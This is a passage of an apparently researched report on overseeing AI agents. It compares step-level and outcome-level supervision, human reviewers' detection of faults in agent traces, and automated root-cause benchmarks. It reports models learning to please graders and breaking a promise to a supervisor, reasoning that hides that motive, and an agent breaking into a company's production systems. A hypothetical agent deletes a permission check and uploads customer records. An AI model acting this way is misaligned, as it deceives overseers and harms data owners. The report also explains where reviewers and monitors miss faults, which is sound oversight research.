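Tracking where data came from would not reveal the deleted permission check, because no data moves when the agent deletes the check. The reviewer of that edit still needs to see the code that relied on it.

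## Supervising each step or only the result when training models

Premise 4 is that reviewers who see the steps can find faults that the result alone doesn't show. Researchers who train language models have tested a similar idea by comparing *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on the final result only, with *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step. The main experiments use maths problems, where a program can check the answer but a person usually has to check the working.

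### How a reward model scores a solution

A *reward model* scores another model's work. Developers can use the scores to choose the best of several attempts or for *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

To train an outcome reward model, developers collect many solutions, check the final answers automatically, and teach the model to predict which solutions end in the right answer. For a process reward model, people mark the steps in the solutions as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict those marks.

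The two kinds of label differ when a solution reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Suppose a bag holds 16 red marbles and 48 blue ones, and the question is what percentage are blue. The scores in this table are invented.

| Step | Score from a process reward model |
| --- | --- |
| 1. There are 16 + 48 = 64 marbles. | 0.98 |
| 2. The red share is 16/64. | 0.95 |
| 3. Cross out the 6 in both numbers, which leaves 1/4. | 0.10 |
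| 4. 1/4 is 25%. | 0.90 |
| 5. So 100% − 25% = 75% are blue. | 0.97 |

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is not a valid method, but it happens to give the right answer, 1/4. An outcome label marks the whole solution as correct, while a process label marks step 3 as wrong.

Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Here the product is about 0.08 and the lowest step score is 0.10, so either one exposes the bad step. The average is 0.78, which mostly hides it.

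Multiplying step scores works less well for long runs. If a reward model gives each of 300 sound steps a score of 0.99, the product is about 0.05, lower than the score of the flawed marble solution. The lowest step score would still be 0.99. To score an agent's run by the product, a developer would have to adjust for the run's length.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared supervising each step with supervising only the result, using grade-school math problems. They measured the final-answer error rate, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and the trace error rate, which is the share of *right* answers whose written working contains at least one wrong step. Someone who checks only the answers will miss every trace error.

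In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly calculates that he uses six a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and gives the right answer, 12.

For each problem, the models wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then picked one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| How the model was trained | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
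| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows support premise 4. The two models' answers are almost equally good, but the model trained only on answers had faulty working nearly twice as often. The size of the gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed about the steps. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% if it counted every error that either saw.

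The last two rows are closer to a comparison of reviewers, since the same model wrote the solutions and only the method of picking among them differed. Step labels made little difference here. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

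They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In the database example, uploading customer records does not make any test fail, so training a reward model on test results would give it no signal that such uploads are bad.

### A larger test with step labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, whereas Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong step.

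Stopping there kept the comparison fairer. If a solution is entirely correct, both kinds of supervision give the same information. If it contains a mistake, the outcome label should show that something is wrong, and the step labels also show where.

To test the reward models, the researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. For each problem, a program checked the final answer of the solution that each reward model scored highest.

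| Method of picking | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The process reward model's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process reward model solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many. The process model's were mostly ones that had fooled an earlier version of it, which makes each label more informative. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best process reward model took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

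- whether the final answer matched the correct one
- the large model's verdict on the whole solution, without saying where any mistake was
- the large model's verdict on each step

The marble solution would pass the answer check. A reviewer judging the whole solution would mark it wrong, and one labeling each step would mark step 3 wrong.

Step labels worked best at every amount of data, but whole-solution verdicts also worked noticeably better than answer checks. The benefit of step labels therefore looks larger when the baseline is answer checks. Lightman and colleagues consider whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline, because competition problems may be unusually easy to answer correctly with wrong reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader.

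For premise 4, the gap between answer checks and whole-solution verdicts matters more than the further gain from step labels. Both answer checks and whole-solution verdicts give one label per solution, but only the verdicts come from a judge that has looked at the steps. Step labels add a further gain by reporting where the mistake is. That helps a model learn and would help a developer fix the code, but the reviewer has already found the mistake by then.

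### The theoretical case for outcomes

Step labels are expensive. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a model can learn the same things from outcomes alone as from step labels, without vastly more data.

Total scores can show how much each step is worth because different runs share steps. Suppose a job has two steps, and an agent can do each one carefully or carelessly. A job scores 2 if both steps are careful, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Comparing the totals shows that each careful step adds one point, even though nobody graded the steps individually.

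In the theorem, a run has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends on the situation and the action taken. The learner sees n past runs, each with only its total reward. It looks for the step-by-step reward function, r̂, whose sums best fit those totals. The question is how well r̂ predicts the performance of a new policy, π, meaning a new way of choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

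|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the total reward the new policy would actually earn on average, and J_r̂(π) is the total that r̂ predicts. |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the past runs did. If the new policy relies on actions that the past runs rarely tried, C is very large and the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

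Coverage of single actions is enough, which is surprising because earlier analyses suggested that learning from outcomes might require enough data to cover complete runs. Suppose the past runs chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the situation depends only on the step number, each action the new policy takes is twice as common as it was in the past runs, so C is 2. But the new policy's complete run is about a million times as common as it was before.

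The proof also assumes that the step rewards add up to the total, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the past runs are independent. "Not much harder" can still mean needing far more data, since the learner needs 1,000 times as many runs to keep the same guarantee when each run is ten times as long.

One condition fits language models poorly. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its situation at each step includes everything it has written so far. Jia and colleagues note that covering the last situation therefore means covering the whole run, so the advantage disappears. The same probably applies to a coding agent, whose conversation grows with every command.

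Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when a run's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, learning from outcomes can require H times as many runs as learning from steps, ignoring constants, where H is the number of steps. When a run counts as a success only if *every* step succeeds, the number of runs required can double with each extra step. By their formula, a 20-step task of this kind can take more than 260,000 runs to learn even moderately well. The task is like a lock with 20 switches that opens for only one setting. A failed attempt reveals almost nothing about which switches are wrong, whereas feedback on each switch would reveal the right setting after one attempt.

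Learning through trial and error has similar exceptions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient method for learning from outcomes alone, but also a two-step task that is easy to learn with feedback on each step and exponentially harder without it.

The security of an agent's work depends more on its worst step than on how many steps it did well. If an agent uploads customer records during a 300-step database move, the move has failed, even if the agent did the other 299 steps well.

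The larger gap between the theorem and review is that the theorem takes the totals as given. It describes how a learner can divide up blame once the outcome score reflects the harm, but not how people notice the harm, which they must do before it can count against the total. If the company scores the database move by whether the tests pass, the upload never lowers the score, and the learner will never find out that it was a mistake, however many runs it does.

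### Problems with step labels

Process supervision needs a definition of a step, and the usual one is arbitrary. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for each step. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) separated steps by blank lines and found that, more than half the time, a reward model's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. They suggest that a useful "thinking step" is often longer than the text between two blank lines. An agent's actions have clearer boundaries but vary in size, since one action may list a folder and the next may run a 200-line script.

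People also disagree about which steps are wrong. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled data because the labellers disagreed too much with others or the problem was ambiguous. OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as neutral, which let them postpone some decisions about whether a step was wrong, for example when it was technically valid but misleading.

Errors that the model later corrects are even harder to label. The DeepMind study counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, which is reasonable for a short solution that never recovers. But coding agents routinely write something that fails, read the error message and fix it. Under this rule, almost all of the seven-hour Codex run described earlier could count as wrong because of one early bug that the agent fixed minutes later. A useful label for agents would have to separate mistakes the agent can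 undo, such as a bad edit, from those it can't, such as the upload.

Developers can avoid paying labellers by calculating step labels from outcomes. They let the model continue many times from the same point and measure how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that this can work if the label measures how much a step changes the expected result, but that using the expected result itself can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 70% is bad, even though 70% may look like a good score.

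However, labels of this kind don't help with premise 4. The upload doesn't change the chance of passing the tests, so its label would be neutral. Each step has its own label, but the label is based only on the result, so it misses any fault that doesn't show up there.

### Checking every few steps

Chen and colleagues varied the size of the checked unit directly. In their experiments, one model writes solutions to maths problems and a process reward model checks them every g steps. The search works like this:

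1. The reward model scores several partial solutions, and the search keeps the best.
2. The writing model extends each of these by g − 1 steps without a check.
3. It then writes several alternatives for the next step of each, and the reward model scores them all.

The reward model checks the work after every step when g = 1, and only picks among finished solutions when g is as large as the whole solution.

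A monkey typing at random illustrates the appeal of frequent checks. If a checker looks at every letter, the monkey needs about 26 attempts per letter, or 130 for a five-letter word. If the checker looks only at complete words, the monkey needs about 12 million. But the example assumes that the checker never makes mistakes, and Chen and colleagues point out that more frequent checks also cost more.

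With real models, the best interval between checks depended on how good the model writing the solutions was. The strongest one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with a check every three steps. It solved about 88% of 500 MATH problems, using a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with a check after every step. A weaker general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on these problems with a check after every step. On harder competition problems, less frequent checks tended to help every model, given enough computation. With a large amount of computation, a large reward model that checked every second step also beat a small one that checked every step.

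Uesato and colleagues had seen a hint of this in early experiments, where picking the best candidate after each step gave 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers than picking among complete solutions. A reward model may judge an unfinished argument badly, and checking early can discard a good solution that starts awkwardly.

These results count against the idea that a smaller unit is always better, even for a checker that doesn't tire. Fewer checks also free up computation for trying more solutions, so the results don't show that the reward model detects more errors in larger units. The models were also small, and all the tasks were maths. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) still describes the best mix of check sizes as an open question. For a company overseeing agents, the most plausible lesson is that a more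 reliable agent can go longer between checks, at least where the company can still undo damage it finds late. Unlike a maths solution, which can always be thrown away, the customer records can't be recalled.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever the grader rewards, whether or not its developers want that behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency. It is difficult to observe because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself, as long as the grader rewards proper work.

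The researchers separated the grader's influence from that of users or developers by changing what models believed each party preferred. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, written like news articles or research papers, in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, that preference influences the model's behaviour more than the other party's does.

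They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions on average sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which of two ways to write a loop. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

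| What the documents led the model to believe | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so a test under that condition would have made it look like the safer model.

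This was not a comparison of step and outcome supervision, so it isn't evidence that step labels solve the problem. A model could learn to write steps that look good to the person or program grading them. Uesato and colleagues give one theoretical reason to prefer step feedback. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction gains by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead grade each action on its own, the reward for a nudge doesn't grow when their preferences later change. That removes a reason to manipulate future grades, but the assistant can still gain by making the current action look better than it is.

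The study also shows that a model's reasoning steps don't always reveal why it acted as it did. Two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42%, in tests designed to bring out this behaviour. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model did what the grader wanted without mentioning the grader, so a reviewer who read all the reasoning would not have found the explanation.

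### Labellers and reviewers

Training experiments measure how well models learn from a signal, and mostly don't measure reviewers' attention. The people who labelled steps worked in conditions that make faults easier to notice. The solutions were short, averaging about 6 labelled steps at DeepMind and 11 at OpenAI, compared with 300 in the database move. Faults were also common, because both teams chose problems or solutions that the models tended to get wrong. Dangerous commands are much rarer in an agent's run, which makes them easier to miss.

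Labellers' mistakes also matter less than reviewers' mistakes. If labellers wrongly pass one bad step in ten, a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels may still learn the general pattern. If a reviewer wrongly passes the upload, there are no later examples to offset the mistake.

So premise 4 only partly carries over. The maths experiments show that steps can contain faults that aren't visible in the result, whoever reads them. They don't show whether people who read an agent's steps find those faults. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *FindTheFlaws* that it is also unclear whether the benefits of step supervision extend from maths to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut.

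They also point out that research on overseeing AI mostly tests whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a solution, and far less often whether the judge found the real flaw. The difference matters for unit size because a reviewer who rejects the 1,200-line database change for its length has reached the right verdict, but might approve the same deleted permission check in a 100-line change.

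## People checking a finished agent run

Step labels in training show that an agent's steps can contain faults that aren't visible in the result. For premise 4 to hold in practice, people also have to find those faults, usually after the agent has finished and while they have other work to do. The experiments on this are small, and their results are mixed. A record of the steps helps people notice that an agent skipped something or sent data to the wrong place. But it can also convince them that a wrong answer is right, because the agent's approach seems sensible.

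### Errors that people missed in full traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and runs code. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

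In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent or try again. Among the attempts that finished, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those runs noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI displayed a question about it and one because they happened to be watching at the time. In the pizza order that went wrong, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log, and the participant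 believed this even though the browser showed only two.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and struggled to resume following them after doing something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but an estimated ticket price doesn't look wrong, so it gives them no reason to open the trace. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

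### Three ways to summarise a run

The researchers then tested shorter views. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They used three views, with the full trace always available beside them:

- a flowchart of the main actions in order
- a short text explaining the answer, with citations linked to screenshots
- a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that someone buying a museum membership doesn't want to bring guests

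| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per task | 6 min 31 s | 6 min 30 s | 8 min 45 s |

People did worst on wrong answers with the view that focused most on the process. But each view had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the gap. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, a difference as large as 39% versus 65% would arise by chance about 14% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

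Participants also spent the most time with the requirements view and consulted the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Participants may have caught more errors with the list partly because using it led them to return to the trace.

### A faster interface with the same catch rate

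For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant places in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two views.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The published averages can also be used to calculate how many errors people found.

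| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The catch rate was 54% with both views. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

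The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. That difference disappeared with the new interface. The numbers are small, though, with 11 missed errors in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

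The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement made people more confident. They had written the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also use a browser, and many checked the work by doing the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the two views, and it would not be possible for a task like a 300-step database migration.

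*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. Explanations written by a language model helped people judge AI answers more efficiently without losing accuracy, but made them trust and rely on the AI more.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants who used the three summaries accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent that goes about a task sensibly is probably more likely to get it right, so judging by the process has some merit. One participant also caught an error this way, by noticing that the agent had never checked whether whoever wrote a review had a child, which the task required.

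An agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out one step badly. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to look up the prices, work out the cost of four visits and compare it with the cost of the passes. A flowchart of those steps could look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it, so a reviewer who saw only the flowchart could think the agent was competent and miss the error.

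*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 248 people used a simulated assistant that wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. The researchers rated three of the plans as sound and three as flawed. Among the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the sound plans, and about 87% trusted the flawed ones.

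Some of that trust was reasonable, because one of the flawed plans still led to the right outcome about three-quarters of the time. Another never did, because it combined the two currency trades the user had asked for into one step, and the assistant missed one of them. Between 80% and 89% of participants trusted this plan, but just over half trusted the outcome after the assistant had carried it out. More people therefore noticed the fault from the result than from the plan, which is the reverse of what premise 4 might suggest. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so it can't show what went wrong later.

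Some participants approved each action as the assistant worked. This clearly helped with only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct outcomes from about 5% to 23%. In that task, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Developers also rely on plans when they review finished code. Five of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and then raised anything they didn't like. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer compared the agent's actions with the reasons it gave for them, which can show that the agent was consistent but not that it was right. None of these checks would catch the upload in the database example. The plan probably wouldn't mention an outside service, the tests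 pass, and the agent's stated reason for the upload, "convert the file format", is true.

### A workflow view that showed a missing link

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for premise 4 in people. It presents Trace2Flow, a system that turns the record of a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and each line shows data passing from one operation to another. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

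Twenty regular users of AI agents each judged two or three finished office tasks, some with the graph and some without it. Without the graph, they saw the original prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the output. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that everyone who got the same task saw the same error. Participants judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

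| Error in the run | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the articles meant for a chat channel with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

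The error with the customer reviews fits premise 4 most closely. The agent was supposed to add only new reviews to a spreadsheet, but it read the existing ones, ignored them, and added everything. The error was hard to see in the spreadsheet, but the graph showed that the agent hadn't used the existing reviews to choose which ones to add. Nobody found the error without the graph. Four of the six people who had the graph didn't notice the missing link either, and the groups are so small that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

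Anyone who carefully compared the output with the task could see the swapped articles and the missing sheet, and the graph made that comparison easier. One participant saw two lines leading to two sheets and said, "There should be a third branch". The graph helped least with the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right step and the only question was whether the place existed.

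Every run in this study contained an error, so the graph may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good runs from bad. But participants also understood the runs better with the graph, naming 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and correctly answering 82% of questions about the process, compared with 57%.

How people used the information seems to have mattered more than which view they had. Those who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the graph in 0 of 2. People who looked at both without comparing them were right in 4 of 8. Those who checked one source against another, such as the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so the difference may be partly because careful people compare sources and also do better in general.

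A graph helped in Wu and colleagues' study, while the flowchart did worst in the Magentic-UI study, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in the Magentic-UI study could open the full trace, whereas Wu and colleagues compared people who had a detailed record of the steps with people who had little more than a checklist. Their study therefore supports showing people the steps, but it doesn't show that a graph is better than a log.

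The two diagrams also contained different information. The flowchart showed the order of the actions, and the customer-review run would have looked fine in it, because reading the old reviews and then adding the new ones is the correct order. The fault was in which data the steps used, and the Trace2Flow graph showed that for each step.

### An earlier experiment on step-by-step checking

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared units of different sizes more directly. In its experiment, 18 people each analysed data with three versions of an assistant that used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. The conversational version did the whole analysis before the user could step in. The phase-by-phase version stopped after stating its assumptions, after writing a plan,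 and after writing the code. The step-by-step version stopped after each small part of the analysis.

The researchers chose tasks that the assistant always got wrong without help, and told participants they were responsible for finding its mistakes. Even so, in 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when at least one mistake remained.

| Version | Attempts declared finished with a fault remaining |
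| --- | --- |
| Conversational | 13 of 36 |
| Phase by phase | 10 of 36 |
| Step by step | 8 of 36 |

These results favor smaller units, but differences this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The two versions with more stops also let people edit the code and ask side questions, so unit size was not the only difference.

Participants' impressions differed more clearly. They felt more in control and found the work easier to verify with both versions that stopped along the way. As with the new Magentic-UI interface, people felt better about their checking without clearly catching more. One participant felt less need to check the finished analysis after inspecting each step. That is reasonable if the earlier inspections caught every fault, but any fault they missed may then not be checked again.

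### Where faults in the database move would show

Faults that leave the result looking fine may be fairly common. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which up to 27% of agents' failures corrupted something while the results looked correct.

Suppose the database move has two more faults besides the one in the code and the one in the steps. The old database stored times in local time, but the agent treated them as UTC, the international standard time. The company's nightly billing program, kept in a separate project, also still writes to the old database, and the agent never looked for it.

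| Fault | Finished database | Code change | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted permission check | Visible if someone tries to open another customer's record | Visible | Visible in the edit |
| Upload of customer records | Hidden | Hidden | Visible in two separate steps |
| Wrong time zone | Visible only to someone who knows the correct times | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| Forgotten billing program | Hidden until billing goes wrong | Hidden | Hidden |

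Catching the deleted permission check doesn't depend on premise 4, because a reviewer of the code or a good test could find it.

Suppose an agent converts a file of customer records by uploading it to an outside service, which the company's rules forbid. Whether a reviewer notices the upload depends on how the steps are shown. A flowchart with a box labelled "convert file format" would look reasonable. A graph of the data would connect the customer records to the outside service, but the reviewer would still have to compare this with the company's rule. A checklist that included the rule would help, as long as the item wasn't ticked based on the agent's own description of what it did.

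The time zone error resembles the fictional place in the CV. Reviewers can see both the step and its output, but neither looks wrong to someone who doesn't know how the old database stored times. A list of the agent's assumptions would probably help most here, because someone at the company could check a statement like "I assumed the old times were in UTC". But the agent may leave that assumption off the list if it never considered the choice.

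No record of the run would show the forgotten billing program, because the agent did nothing about it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies worried about such gaps. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. To catch the omission, a reviewer needs a separate list of everything that uses the database. Writing that list before reading the agent's plan would be best, because reviewers have little reason to ask what's missing from a plan that looks complete.

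## How automated reviewers cope with long changes and long runs

The evidence so far for premise 1, that reviewers notice a smaller share of faults as the unit grows, is about human reviewers. The premise might not hold for automated reviewers, because a model can read a 1,200-line change in seconds and doesn't lose patience. Models tend to score worse on longer runs and larger changes, but in most tests the long examples also differ from the short ones in other ways. In a test that changed little except the length, five of seven models handled the longer examples well.

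### Four ways to give a model a long run

The simplest way to review a long change or run is to put the whole record into one prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so the developer has to cut whatever doesn't fit. Even when everything fits, the model may miss an important detail in so much text.

The developer can instead divide the record into pieces. The model might read the steps in order and judge each one, or it might do a binary search, deciding which half of the run contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Either way, it can miss links between pieces. In a binary search, one wrong choice also discards the half that contains the error. A 145-step run takes seven or eight choices, so if the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will find the right step in only about one run in five or six.

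Summaries make the record shorter, but they can leave out the decisive fact, as with the layered summaries described earlier.

The model can also use tools to search the record and open selected parts, leaving the rest unread. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that models with such tools tend to settle early on a plausible explanation. In one set of failed runs with a median length of about 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 tokens before its first answer.

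The researchers then told each model to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. They tested this on 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the catch rate with the share of reports that are correct. Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 by the fourth turn, but reached only 0.479 when they just asked it to reconsider. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction, so asking that model to reconsider seems to have been enough.

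More searching doesn't always help. On runs of a few thousand tokens, the model had already read most of the record, and further prompting often made it switch to a wrong answer.

People who investigate long runs also need several passes. Raj and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent using OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed earlier.

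### Finding the decisive error

In several benchmarks, a model gets the record of a failed run and has to find where it went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *decisive* if the run would have succeeded had that one step been corrected and the rest followed correctly from it. The model has to name the earliest decisive error. In the database example, that is the step where the agent first treated local times as UTC, not the later steps that copied the wrong times.

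Longer runs contain more mistakes that look decisive but aren't. In a sample of 50 failed runs, people found 381 errors, about 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% were never repaired but did no harm; one was a miscount of search results that no later step used.

Qi and colleagues tested existing methods, which found the faulty step in 35 to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. Their own system, TrajDebug, stayed above 20% on the longest runs. For each step, it shows a model the step and the task instructions in full, the previous two steps in moderate detail, and a brief outline of everything earlier. The model may report an error only if it can quote both the mistake and what it contradicts. The system then sets aside errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no visible effect,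 and a model chooses among the rest.

Part of the drop on long runs may occur because the simple prompts in this comparison cut off long records, which can remove the text containing the error. When the researchers made TrajDebug cut its records in the same way instead of summarising them, its average accuracy on two sets of runs fell from 39% to 18%. That fall overstates the effect of cutting, because a simple prompt with the same cut scored 30%. The later stages of TrajDebug probably depend on the summaries.

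### Accuracy by length of run

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task with 1,140 failed runs from five sources. The median run has 145 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the root error. In one run, an agent planning a trip records nightly lodging prices as if they covered two nights. A later check corrects a different budget mistake but leaves the lodging total unchanged, so a reviewer starting from the final plan has to trace the wrong total back through steps that seemed to confirm it.

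The researchers' own method, RCTA, summarises segments of the run, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It also retrieves any instructions another agent gave beforehand, in case they already contained the error. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, named the exact faulty step with RCTA and with three simpler methods.

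| Steps in the run | Whole record at once | Step by step | Binary search | RCTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 23.6% |

Accuracy with the whole record falls by a factor of about ten from the shortest runs to the longest. Stronger models do better, but they don't solve the problem. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step 17% of the time from the whole record, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

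Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the scoring. A random guess is right one time in 10 on a 10-step run and one time in 145 on a 145-step run, so naming the exact step gets harder with length even if the model analyses both runs equally well. People also find this hard. Two people who independently labelled the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of their pairs of answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the researchers scored the models.

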